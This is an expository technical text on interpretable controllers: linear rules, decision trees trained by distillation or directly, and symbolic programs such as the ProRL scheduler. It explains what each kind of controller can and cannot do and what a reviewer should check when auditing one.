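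A controller's behavior also depends on how often the software updates it. In a study of robot control software, *Beyond the Control Equations* (2026) found that PID was the most common feedback law, at 30%, and that most of the laws were designed for continuous systems. A computer, however, acts only at intervals. Suppose a quantity x, which should be zero, changes at the rate u per second, and the controller sets u = −5x. In continuous time, any error dies out. If the software recalculates u every 0.1 seconds, each step multiplies the error by 0.5, so it still dies out. If it recalculates only every 0.5 seconds, the multiplier is −1.5, so the error changes sign at each step and grows. A file that lists the gains but not the update interval is therefore incomplete.

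An inaccurate model can also produce a controller that keeps the system stable but breaks a safety limit. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a simplified linear model to train a small neural network to balance a pendulum on a moving cart. In a more accurate model of the laboratory equipment, the network still balanced the pendulum but pushed the cart past its safety limit of 0.2 metres. A linear controller designed with the same simplified model could fail in the same way.

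### Linear rules for walking robots

In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) used linear rules to control six simulated bodies, from a swimmer to a humanoid. Their results challenged many researchers' assumption that difficult movement tasks needed neural networks. Their method, Augmented Random Search (ARS), starts with a table of gains all set to zero. At each step, it tries many random changes to the whole table in the simulator, along with the opposite of each change. It then combines the results to move the table towards the changes that earned more reward.

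The comparison with soft actor-critic (SAC), a leading method for training neural networks, was mixed:

| Task | Simulator steps | Linear rule (ARS), average return | Neural network (SAC), average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | about 3,000 |
| Walker | 5 million | 4,205 | about 3,500 |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | about 2,500 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | about 11,500 |

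In their best runs, Mania and colleagues scored 11,600 points on the humanoid task, the highest score then reported. A humanoid could earn about 5,000 of those points just by staying upright. Training was also unreliable. Across 100 random starting points, about 70% of runs succeeded on most tasks, but only 20% succeeded on Walker. Some of the humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

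Later work suggests that the result was partly due to easy tasks. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, moved five of the same bodies with simple oscillators that had about a dozen adjustable numbers. The oscillators ignored the body's state, although a simple controller at each joint still tracked the positions they set. They did better than ARS overall, but SAC did better than both. On a real four-legged robot, the oscillators were faster than SAC. Their speed fell from 0.55 metres per second in simulation to 0.36, while the SAC network's fell from 0.81 to 0.04.

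Linear rules have since controlled much harder movements. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion on Sloped Terrains* (Paigwar, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) describes a linear rule with 220 gains that walked a simulated four-legged robot over slopes of up to 11 degrees. Engineers had made the task much easier by choosing 11 relevant inputs and having the rule adjust the shape of each foot's path, which ordinary PID controllers then followed.

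In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) let K change over time. During training, a neural network produces a new table of gains for each moment of a recorded movement. The gains depend on the point in the movement, not on the body's actual state, which makes this gain scheduling by time. Xie and colleagues also penalise large gains, because earlier linear policies, including those of Mania and colleagues, relied on unrealistically fast leg vibrations. Simulated humanoids performed backflips and climbed walls with these policies, and training went about as well as with ordinary networks or better. A real Spot robot kept a steady gait while swinging its arm, using tables calculated in advance. It changed tables 15 times a second, so one 0.6-second gait cycle needs nine tables.

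The method needs a reference movement to imitate, and longer movements give the reviewer more tables to read. A 15-second table-tennis drill at 30 tables a second produces 450 tables, each with a row for each of the humanoid's 28 joints. A reviewer could work out any single action but could hardly understand the controller as a whole.

### What a linear rule cannot do

Steering around an obstacle shows the main limitation of linear controllers. A car should swerve hardest when the obstacle is almost straight ahead, and hardly at all when it is far to one side. But a rule that multiplies the obstacle's sideways offset by a gain steers hardest for objects far to the side and not at all for one straight ahead. Adding a constant only changes the offset at which the car doesn't steer.

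A controller that picks the action with the highest linear score, as the MountainCar rule does, can switch abruptly between actions, but each action still gets a single unbroken region of inputs. With temperature as its only input, such a controller cannot sound an alarm when a tank is too hot or too cold and stay silent in between. If the "alarm" score is higher than the "no alarm" score at both extremes, it is also higher everywhere between them, because the difference between the scores is a straight line.

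Physical limits can force a purely linear controller to respond weakly to everyday errors. If a brake can deliver at most 8 metres per second squared and errors can reach 80 metres, a linear rule that respects the limit needs a gain of 0.1 or less. A rule with a higher gain and a cap on its output does better. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) proves for one benchmark problem that a neural controller whose output can level off in this way has a lower expected cost than every linear controller in the class considered. Engineers often add the cap by hand, which adds only one line for a reader to check.

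The designer can easily fix the tank alarm by adding the square of the temperature as an input. The rule is still a weighted sum, but it can now separate the extremes from the middle. *HypEMBER* (2026) describes a method that automates this by choosing a few terms from a library of such combinations, with a penalty for each term it keeps. The designer can also put different linear rules at the leaves of a decision tree.

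A linear controller cannot work directly from camera images. It gives each pixel a fixed weight, but a pedestrian who moves one metre to the left appears in different pixels. Another component has to find the pedestrian before the controller can use the distance to them.

### When the gains become hard to read

How much a measurement can change a linear controller's score depends on both its weight and its range. In the MountainCar score for pushing left, velocity has a weight of 30.8 and position a weight of 0.97, a ratio of about 32. But velocity varies by only 0.14 in total, while position varies by 1.8. Over their full ranges, velocity can change the score by about 4.3 and position by 1.7, a ratio of only 2.5.

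Developers can rescale each input by subtracting its average and dividing by its typical spread. Mania and colleagues could not train the humanoid without this step. Rescaling lets a reviewer compare gains directly, but the reviewer needs the averages and spreads to convert them back to gains per metre or degree.

Correlated inputs are more likely to mislead a reviewer. Suppose the cruise controller receives the car's speed from both the wheels and a satellite receiver, with weights of +10 and −11.25. While the sensors agree, the rule behaves exactly like the original with its single weight of −1.25. But the first weight, read alone, seems to mean that the car accelerates more the faster it goes. If the wheel sensor reads 0.2 metres per second too high, the car accelerates by an extra 2 metres per second squared. A reviewer should therefore consider related inputs together and calculate what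 happens when they disagree.

Reviewing every gain in a linear controller becomes impractical with hundreds of inputs. The humanoid in the 2018 experiments has 376 measurements and 17 actions, so its linear rule contains 6,392 gains, more than the roughly 4,500 weights in the cruise-control network.

Designers can reduce the number of gains by making the controller sparse, which means setting most gains to zero. Lin, Fardad and Jovanović (2011), in *Design of Optimal Sparse Feedback Gains via the Alternating Direction Method*, add a penalty for nonzero gains, increase it gradually, and then readjust the gains that remain. For a chain of 50 masses joined by springs, the best ordinary controller has 5,000 gains. Keeping about 2% of them, or roughly 100, made performance only about 8% worse. That is enough for the force on each mass to depend only on its own position and velocity. These gains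 are nearly the same for every mass except near the ends of the chain, so a reader can summarize the controller with two numbers and a note about the ends.

The loss in performance from using fewer gains is sometimes larger. In a network of 100 unstable units, keeping 8% of the gains made performance 28% worse. Lin and colleagues also warn that deleting entries from the best full controller can make the system unstable. A developer who simplifies a table of gains for the review body has made a new controller and needs to repeat the stability check.

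Sometimes a table has few zeros only because of how the designer wrote the controller. Hansson and Löfberg (2026), in *Sparse Feedback Implementation for Sender–Receiver Transportation Linear-Quadratic Control*, study goods moving between storage sites. In the usual form, the best controller can make every shipment depend on the stock at every site. They rewrite the same controller, without approximation, using quantities that follow the network of transport links, and most of the entries in the new tables are zero. A reviewer who receives a table with few zeros can reasonably ask the developer whether an equivalent sparse form exists.

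## Decision trees and how they are obtained

A decision tree sorts states with yes-or-no questions, and several of its leaves can hold the same action, so it can do some things that a linear rule cannot. The tank alarm that should sound at both extremes, for example, needs only two questions: is the temperature above 90 degrees, and if not, is it below 10? Both "yes" leaves sound the alarm, and the remaining leaf does nothing.

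Developers can write a small tree by hand, but they usually either train a neural network and copy it into a tree, or train the tree directly. A review body needs to know which method they used, because with some methods the test scores come from a different controller than the one people read.

### One-input questions and weighted sums

The most readable trees are axis-aligned, meaning that each question compares one measurement with one threshold, such as "is the gap under 30 metres?" Each leaf covers a box of states, which a reviewer can describe by a range for each measurement, such as a gap between 30 and 45 metres and a speed above 20 metres per second.

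An oblique tree compares a weighted sum of measurements with a threshold. For example, the question "Is the gap minus 1.5 × own speed under 8?" exactly matches the cruise-control formula's test for whether the car is too close. Questions that use only one input can only approximate this sloping boundary with a staircase. As speed increases from 0 to 40 metres per second, the right distance rises from 8 to 68 metres. A staircase that stays within 5 metres of that distance needs six steps, which require 11 questions and 12 leaves.

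The oblique tree is shorter, but each question is harder to understand. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, show two trees for cart-pole, a task in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The axis-aligned tree begins by checking whether the pole's velocity is at most −0.8. The other tree begins with this sum:

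−1.14 × cart position − 0.30 × cart velocity + 0.94 × pole angle + 0.11 × pole velocity + 0.99

Reading this question involves the same problems with units and correlated inputs as reading a linear controller, and those problems recur at every other question in the tree.

Designers can sometimes get sloping boundaries from one-input questions by adding a calculated input. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) does this for cart-pole with an input called "pole urgency". A cruise-control designer could add the difference between the actual gap and the desired gap. The reviewer then has to check the formula for that input as well as the tree.

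A tree has one more leaf than it has questions, so a "node" count that includes both is about twice the number of leaves. Trees with the same number of leaves can have paths of very different lengths. With 16 leaves, a balanced tree needs four questions per decision, but a rule list, in which every "yes" ends at a leaf, can need 15.

Leaf count is only a rough guide to a decision tree's readability. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, use it as their measure but warn that a larger tree may be easier to read than a smaller one if its inputs are clearer.

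### Copying a neural network into a tree

Developers train a neural network by repeatedly changing its weights a little in the direction that raises the return. This doesn't work directly for a tree, because moving a threshold slightly changes the action abruptly in the few states near the threshold and leaves it unchanged in all others, so there is no smooth slope to follow. Many developers therefore train a network first (the teacher) and then train a tree (the student) to copy it, which is called distillation.

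The simplest method is behaviour cloning. The teacher runs the system while software records each state and the action the teacher takes in it. A standard algorithm such as CART then builds the tree from these records. It finds the question about a single input that best separates the teacher's actions, splits the data by the answer, and repeats the search on each side.

Behaviour cloning is limited because the recordings contain only states that the teacher reached. Suppose a good teacher never lets the car get within 10 metres of the one ahead. The student then has no examples at shorter distances, so if a small mistake brings it to 8 metres, its next action is little more than a guess and may make things worse.

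*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a student that errs in a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits can, in the worst case, make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, that is 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100 mistakes, or one at every step.

Their solution is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

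1. The teacher drives, and the software fits a first student to the recordings.
2. The student drives and reaches its own states, including bad ones.
3. The teacher labels each of these states with the action it would have taken.
4. The software adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and fits a new student.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the developer keeps the student that did best in validation.

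The student that got too close to the car ahead now has examples of what to do there. Ross and colleagues prove that with enough rounds, the best student's total penalty exceeds the teacher's by at most about uTε. The term ε is the lowest error rate achievable by any controller of the student's class on the collected states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher can recover quickly from any mistake, u is small. With u = 1, the earlier example gives about one mistake instead of 100.

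DAgger has also done better than behaviour cloning in experiments, which supports the theory. Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, used both methods to copy large networks. On a task where a car had to stay in a curving lane, behaviour cloning produced a tree with 256 leaves that scored −359, while DAgger produced one with 16 leaves that scored 395. The network scored 478. Kohler and colleagues distilled roughly 40,000 controllers of several classes and found that DAgger did better on both simple control tasks and simulated robots.

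### Accuracy where mistakes are costly

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. On an empty road, it hardly matters whether the car accelerates slightly or coasts, but close behind a braking lorry the wrong choice causes a crash. In such a task, u can be as large as T because one mistake can lose all later reward. DAgger's guarantee is then no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

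Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this by giving each state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

V(s) is the teacher's expected total reward from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the controller first takes action a and the teacher then takes over. The weight is therefore the loss from the worst action in that state. For example, if V(s) is 100 points on the empty road and the worst action gives an expected total of 99, the weight is 1. If V(s) is 90 behind the lorry and the worst action, accelerating, gives 10, the weight is 80.

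The general method is called Q-DAgger, and the version for trees is VIPER. In each round, VIPER draws training examples in proportion to their weights, then runs CART on them. An example from behind the lorry is drawn 80 times as often as one from the empty road, so CART uses more of its limited number of questions on that situation. The proof for Q-DAgger removes the factor u, but Bastani and colleagues note that the guarantee doesn't strictly cover trees, because the proof requires a smoother fitting problem.

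They also show with an example that a simple agreement rate can mislead. In a small artificial task, a controller that always goes left agrees with the teacher in all but one state but gets no reward, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and gets nearly the maximum. If a developer reports that a tree matches its network 99% of the time, a reviewer should ask how the tree behaves in the other 1%.

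The weights reflect only what the designers chose to reward. If crossing a stop line carries no penalty, VIPER gives the states near stop lines no extra weight, even if the review body cares about them.

Weighting can make a tree much smaller. For the video game Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs, VIPER needed 769 nodes to reach a perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could check, and 769 nodes is small for that purpose, but a person reading the tree would still have 385 leaves to go through. A tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

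Among trees small enough to read, VIPER's weighting seems to make little difference. Marton and colleagues limited trees to five levels and got an average of 457 on cart-pole with VIPER and 446 with a version of DAgger. Both methods failed on Lunar Lander, in which a craft has to land gently between two flags. VIPER scored −200 and DAgger scored −197, while a successful landing requires a score of 200.

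The likely reason is that a small tree can't reproduce everything a network does. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that distilled trees perform poorly when no tree approximates the teacher well. The best eight-leaf tree may follow a simpler strategy that the teacher never uses, in which case copying the teacher won't produce it. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees were not the best possible for their size.

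A copied tree can have faults that its teacher lacks. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network for a simplified version of Pong into a tree with 31 nodes, which played perfectly in tests. A computer check then showed that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The network handled that case correctly, though it may have had other faults. The researchers repaired the tree by adding one question at the top, which a reviewer could read as a single line, to select a safer action in the problem states. A second check found no further failures.

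### Pruning a copied tree

The size of a distilled tree depends partly on how large the developer lets it grow. Ringer and Tokic allowed up to 1,024 leaves and found that even the cart-pole tree grew far beyond what the task needed. They then tested three ways of cutting such trees down:

- Maximum-depth pruning replaces everything below a chosen level with leaves, each holding the most common action among the examples that reach it.
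- Impurity pruning stops splitting once nearly all the examples at a point have the same action.
- Adaptive pruning runs the controller, counts how often it uses each part of the tree, and tries removing the least-used parts. It keeps a cut only if the return stays above a set minimum.

Each cut changes the controller. The software then merges neighbouring leaves that hold the same action, which makes the tree shorter without changing what it does in any state.

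Adaptive pruning worked best on most tasks. For a version of Lunar Lander in which the controller sets the engines' power, it reduced the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while the average score fell from 236.5 to 206.4. The score did not fall steadily as the tree shrank. Trees with 116 to 126 leaves scored only 137 to 164, and removing one more leaf from the 32-leaf tree lowered the score to 168. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because scores also varied between landings, with a spread of 91 points for the 32-leaf tree. A developer who picks the highest-scoring tree from a long series of pruned trees is therefore partly selecting for luck, and should test that tree again on new runs.

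Adaptive pruning also records each accepted cut and its measured effect on the return. An auditor can use this record to see which rules were removed and what the developer knew about the consequences.

The record is worth reading closely because the parts of a tree that a controller rarely uses may be the ones for emergencies. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that some little-used parts are crucial, which is why they check the return after every cut. But the check works only if the emergency occurs in the test runs. If no simulated drive includes a stationary lorry on a motorway, the software can remove the branch that brakes for one without lowering the return. A review body can ask the developer to mark such branches as protected before pruning begins.

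Some tasks need large trees, and even these can score far below the networks they copy. With 1,024 leaves, the half-cheetah tree scored 5,023 against its network's 8,898, and the tree for a walking robot scored 1,815 against 3,917. Occasionally a tree outscores its network. On the standard Lunar Lander, the tree scored 233 and the network 149, perhaps because the network had adapted too closely to its training runs.

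### Soft trees and what hardening does to them

To train a tree directly, developers can replace its yes-or-no answers with probabilities. The result is a differentiable or soft tree. The probability of a "yes" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b)))

where x lists the measurements, w holds their weights, b is the threshold and α sets how sharply the answer changes from no to yes. This S-shaped function is called a sigmoid. A small change in any weight now changes the output slightly, so the methods for training neural networks work.

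A soft tree is hard to read because every question is a weighted sum of all the measurements, and every leaf contributes to every action in proportion to the probability of reaching it. Developers therefore often harden the tree after training. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) describes this as keeping only the measurement with the largest weight in each question, turning its probabilistic answer into a definite yes or no, and keeping only the most likely action at each leaf.

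Each of these steps can change what the controller does. For example, a tree might have the single question "is the gap over 30 metres?", with a "yes" leaf that accelerates the car at 1 metre per second squared and a "no" leaf that brakes it at 4. With α = 0.5 and a gap of 31 metres, the probability of "yes" is about 0.62. The soft tree's output is 0.62 × 1 + 0.38 × (−4) = −0.9, so the car brakes gently. After hardening, only the "yes" leaf is used, so the car accelerates.

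Dropping measurements can also change what a question tests. In Marton and colleagues' weighted sum for cart-pole, the cart's position has the largest weight, so hardening would reduce the question to whether that position is below 0.87, ignoring the pole.

Hardening sometimes does little harm. Silva and colleagues' cart-pole tree scored 500 before hardening and 499.5 after, but their Lunar Lander tree fell from 97.9 to −88. In Paleja and colleagues' experiments, a soft tree with eight leaves scored 226.4 on Lunar Lander, enough for a successful landing, but −451.6 after hardening. Their lane-keeping tree fell from 465 to about −43,500.

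This is a serious problem for an audit. If a developer trains a soft tree, reports its score of 226 and submits the hardened version as the readable controller, the test results and the readable file belong to different controllers. The file describes the soft tree badly, and a machine run by the hardened tree will probably crash. The reviewer can detect the mismatch by rerunning the tests with the exact file that the developer submitted.

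### Keeping the tree hard during training

Paleja and colleagues avoid the mismatch with interpretable continuous control trees (ICCTs). Even during training, an ICCT chooses actions using questions that each test one measurement and have a definite yes-or-no answer. Training uses the soft version only to calculate how to adjust the weights, because the hard version has no useful slope. Programmers call this the straight-through trick.

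In Paleja and colleagues' example, a question has weights of 2 and 1 and a threshold of 1, and the measurements are 2 and 3. The software keeps only the larger weight and calculates 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, which is positive, so the answer is "yes". The soft version would give a probability of 0.95, and the software uses the slope of the soft version to adjust the weights. In the finished tree, the question becomes "is the first measurement above 0.5?"

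The one remaining difference between training and use is that the controller adds random variation to each action during training, so that it can find better ones. In use, it takes the leaf's output exactly. The questions and formulas that people read are still the ones that training improved.

The leaves of an ICCT hold linear rules, so the tree can respond gradually within each region. To keep these rules short, the developer can limit how many measurements each one uses. In a Lunar Lander tree with one measurement per rule, one path applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 metres per second and the craft's rate of rotation is above zero. Its leaf contains two rules:

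- main engine = 2.1 × tilt + 0.2
- side engines = 9.8 × tilt − 0.5

The simulator keeps the side engines off for any value between −0.5 and 0.5, which explains the −0.5. If the software passes on the numbers unchanged, the side engines stay off while the tilt is between 0 and about 0.1 radians (6 degrees) and correct the tilt outside that range. As with a linear controller, the reviewer needs to know what the equipment does with the output.

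The table gives average returns from Paleja and colleagues' experiments, with the number of parameters in brackets. In the multi-lane ring and Figure-8 tasks, the goal is to keep the surrounding traffic flowing smoothly by controlling one car.

| Controller | Lunar Lander | Lane keeping | Multi-lane ring | Figure-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree copied with DAgger | 184.7 (126) | 395.2 (46) | 1,249.4 (122) | 1,113.8 (46) |
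| Soft tree | 226.4 (86) | 464.7 (226) | 1,248.0 (1,036) | 1,033.2 (466) |
| Soft tree after hardening | −451.6 (37) | −43,526 (61) | 664.5 (77) | 322.9 (61) |
| ICCT, 1 measurement per rule | 190.1 (69) | 437.6 (93) | 1,269.6 (141) | 1,072.4 (93) |
| ICCT, 2 measurements per rule | 258.4 (101) | 458.5 (125) | 1,280.4 (205) | 1,088.6 (125) |
| ICCT, all measurements | 300.5 (165) | 476.6 (253) | 1,248.6 (2,189) | 994.1 (509) |
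| Medium network | 288.7 (222) | 467.9 (407) | 1,239.5 (3,266) | 1,077.7 (1,021) |
| Large network | 298.5 (68,610) | 478.2 (69,377) | 1,011.9 (83,458) | 1,104.3 (73,473) |

On Lunar Lander, an ICCT with 165 parameters scored 300.5 and a network with 68,610 scored 298.5. The difference is too small to show that the tree is better, but matching the network with so few parameters is impressive. However, this version of the tree uses all eight measurements in every rule. Each leaf has 16 gains and two constants, so a reader has 144 numbers to consider in the leaves alone. The tree scored 258.4 with two measurements per rule, which is still a successful landing, and 190.1 with one, which is just short of success.

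On the multi-lane ring, Paleja and colleagues report an improvement of up to 33% over neural networks. That figure compares the best ICCTs with the average of three networks, two of which did badly. The gain over the medium network is about 3%. On Figure-8, the best ICCT did slightly worse than the large network, and a simple tree distilled with DAgger, with 16 leaves and 46 parameters, scored higher than both. The differences are within the uncertainty of the results, but a developer would have good reason to try distillation first on a task like this.

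More measurements per rule didn't always help. On both traffic tasks, the version that used all measurements in each rule did worse than the version that used two. The all-measurements version also had 2,189 parameters on the multi-lane ring, too many for most reviewers to read as a whole.

A small tree does not necessarily drive safely. Paleja and colleagues tested eight controllers on a simulated stretch of the I-94 motorway in Michigan. A tree with four leaves and two measurements per rule earned the highest return, with no collisions, hard braking or unsafe lane changes in ten drives. The largest network had one collision. A tree with four leaves but one measurement per rule made 30 unsafe lane changes in ten drives, although its return was only 6% lower than the best tree's. Paleja and colleagues also argue that a computer can check an ICCT quickly, because the work grows only in proportion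 to the tree's size.

### SYMPOL and later methods

Marton and colleagues use the straight-through trick in SYMPOL, which trains trees that test one input at each split and have a fixed output at each leaf. SYMPOL works with PPO, one of the most common training methods for neural networks. A separate network estimates future rewards during training, but the finished controller doesn't use it, so the reviewer only has to read the tree.

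Training a tree in this way can be unstable, because changing the top question sends many states down different branches at once. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between adjustments as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount. It also removes questions whose answer is already certain. For example, if the gap is under 30 metres, a later question on the same path about whether it is under 40 is unnecessary. After this step, the trees for five control tasks averaged about 50 nodes, of which roughly 25 were leaves.

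SYMPOL's trees scored a perfect 500 on cart-pole, where hardened soft trees averaged 128. On a pendulum swing-up task, they scored −323, much better than the best distilled trees' −854 but worse than the network's −191. On Lunar Lander, they scored −57, better than any other readable tree in the comparison but far below the network's 241.

The trees did best in grid worlds, where the controller's inputs show which objects occupy the squares around it. In a grid world that required crossing lava, the trees scored 0.953 and the network scored 0.760. Trees are better suited to questions such as "is there lava in the square ahead?" than to the sloping boundaries of physical motion.

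Reading one of these trees revealed a fault that its score did not show. In a grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner, SYMPOL's controller reached it consistently. But the tree had no rule for finding the goal, only rules for following the wall and avoiding lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the controller got stuck, as they had predicted from the tree. Neural networks failed in the same way, but the fault was not visible in their weights. After training with the goal and lava in random positions, the new tree included rules for recognising the goal, and it solved the changed worlds.

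No later method has clearly superseded ICCTs for tasks that need finely graded actions. Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with soft, hardened and distilled trees but not with ICCTs. SYMPOL's Lunar Lander score isn't directly comparable because the controller in that version of the task can only switch engines on or off. SYMPOL's main advantage is its simpler leaves, which suit tasks with a short list of possible actions. Vos and Verwer's DTPO (2024) also trains hard trees directly.

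*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) is about training oblique trees, whose questions are weighted sums of measurements. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) adds a penalty during training that pushes each question's weights towards a few measurements. This should make a soft tree easier to read, but its answers are still probabilities. Drawing the tree as a chart of yes-or-no questions hardens it, so the developer needs to test the version in the chart.

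## Programs, formulas and logic rules as controllers

A decision tree can only test conditions until it reaches a leaf, whereas a program can also calculate a new quantity, use it in several places and call other code. A formula may need no branches, and a logic rule can refer to any vehicle ahead without listing each one. These controllers are symbolic, meaning they apply readable operations to named quantities such as gap and speed. If a neural network extracts those quantities from a camera image, the controller is only partly symbolic and the network needs its own review.

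Until recently, researchers rarely trained programs directly. Saulières's survey of papers up to 2024 lists 12 works on learning sets of rules and only three on learning programs. Language models that write code have since made programs much easier to produce.

### A program, a formula and a logic rule

Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, print a short program that swings a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. In words, it has two branches:

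- If the pendulum is more than about 28 degrees from upright, push in the direction it is already moving.
- Otherwise, torque = −9.437 × sin(angle) − 2.746 × angular velocity.

The first branch builds up the swing. The second is almost a linear rule, because the sine of a small angle nearly equals the angle. A careful reader can also see that if the pendulum hangs straight down and perfectly still, its velocity is zero, so the first branch applies no torque and the pendulum never starts moving. The tests used random starting conditions, which would almost never include this one.

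An algebraic formula can express relationships that a linear rule cannot. For example, the braking a car needs to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead is

braking = closing speed² / (2 × gap)

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a gap of 25 metres, the formula gives a braking of 2 metres per second squared. Doubling the closing speed quadruples the braking. A reader can also quickly see two faults in the formula. The braking grows without limit as the gap approaches zero, and because squaring removes the sign, the controller brakes just as hard when the vehicle ahead is pulling away at the same speed.

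First-order logic uses variables that can stand for any object. A rule might be "brake if some vehicle X is in this lane, ahead and closer than 30 metres". The same rule works for any number of vehicles, whereas a decision tree usually needs separate questions about each one. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) describes a method that turns a trained neural network into an ordered list of such rules, which runs in the logic programming language Prolog. If the first matching rule decides the action, a reviewer reading the seventh rule must remember that it applies only when the first six do not.

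### How a computer finds them

Before searching for a symbolic controller, the developer chooses which pieces it may contain and limits its size. For formulas, the pieces are the inputs, numerical constants and operations such as addition or the sine. Symbolic regression then looks for a formula that fits recorded data, such as the states and actions of a trained network. *Interpretable Robotic Friction Learning via Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes genetic programming as the traditional search method. The software starts with random formulas, keeps those that fit best, replaces parts of them or swaps parts between them, and repeats.

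Longer formulas can usually fit the data more closely, so the search needs a way to encourage short ones. *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* (2025) describes a score that combines accuracy with simplicity, while *Reinforcement Learning Based Symbolic Regression for Load Modeling* (2025) limits how deeply operations can be nested. Many programs return a series of formulas, from short and rough to long and accurate. In *Learning Fast Monomial Orders for Gröbner Basis Computations* (2026), the software considers only formulas whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest, then picks the one with the best score. A reviewer can ask for the full series to see how much accuracy the developer gave up for a shorter formula.

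*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) describes the standard search problem for learning logic rules. The developer supplies examples, a description of the permitted rules, and background knowledge such as what counts as "ahead". If the goal is to learn when a network brakes, the positive examples are states in which it braked and the negative examples are states in which it did not. The classical method searches for rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply every positive example and no negative one, so a few wrong labels can rule out a simple answer.

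A gradient relaxation avoids testing rules one by one. In the version that *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes, the developer writes rule templates, each candidate rule gets a weight, and standard neural-network training adjusts the weights. *ANDRE* (2026) needs no templates and handles moderately noisy labels better. If the controller acts on a weighted blend of rules, keeping only the main rule changes the controller's behavior, just as hardening changes a soft tree's.

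People can also do part of the search. In *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers studied the settings that trained networks chose for an optimisation program, wrote a symbolic rule by hand and used software to tune its numbers. The rule beat all existing baselines, even on very large problems.

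### ProRL, a readable factory scheduler

*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) presents ProRL, a system for job shop scheduling. Each job consists of operations that particular machines must carry out in order, and each machine can handle one operation at a time. The aim is to finish the last job as early as possible.

Factories already use simple dispatching rules to choose the next job, and a ProRL program selects which rule to apply at each step. The rules prioritize the job that arrived first, the job with the shortest next operation, the job with the most work remaining, or the job with the most or fewest operations remaining. The program's inputs are five concepts with values between 0 and 1. Two are the shares of machines and of operations that are currently available. The other three measure how unequal the machines' loads, the jobs' remaining times and the operations'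 times are, each calculated as (largest − smallest) / largest.

In ProRL's grammar, a program is either a dispatching rule or a condition with two further programs, one to run if the condition is true and one if it is false. A condition is true when a weighted sum of the five concepts, plus a constant, is above zero. ProRL programs are therefore oblique decision trees with dispatching rules at their leaves. The table gives the numbers in a program that Hu and colleagues published.

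| | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00 | −1.11 |
| Inequality of machine loads | 0.79 | −0.24 |
| Share of machines available | −0.84 | 1.66 |
| Share of operations available | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| Inequality of remaining job times | −0.84 | −1.98 |
| Inequality of operation times | −1.84 | 1.46 |
| Choice if the sum is positive | Most work remaining | Fewest operations remaining |

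If neither sum is positive, the program picks the shortest next operation. With all five concepts at 0.5, the first sum is about 0.24, so the program picks the job with the most work remaining. If the inequality of operation times rises to 0.9, the first sum falls to −0.50 and the second is 0.60, so the program picks the job with the fewest operations remaining. If the inequality of remaining job times then rises to 1, both sums are negative, so the program picks the shortest next operation.

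When Hu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain the program, it answered that the program favours jobs with the most remaining work when "resources are balanced". If "resources" means the machines, this is backwards, because the weight of 0.79 makes that choice more likely when machine loads are unequal. The concept's official name, "machine load balance", is misleading because its value is zero when the loads are perfectly balanced. A reviewer therefore needs the definition of each concept as well as the program.

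ProRL finds its programs in two nested loops, without needing a neural network to copy. The outer loop makes ten variants of the current program by deleting a random part and regrowing it from the grammar, or by swapping one dispatching rule for another. The inner loop tunes each variant's weights by Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to predict which weights are worth trying next. ProRL then keeps the best program and repeats the process.

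Programs can have at most four levels of conditions and 85 tokens, the basic symbols of the language. Four full levels would contain 15 conditions with six numbers each, which is already a lot to read. Hu and colleagues prove a theorem about what such a limit costs:

loss compared with the best possible policy ≤ (L_V + L_Q) / (1 − γ) × c^d

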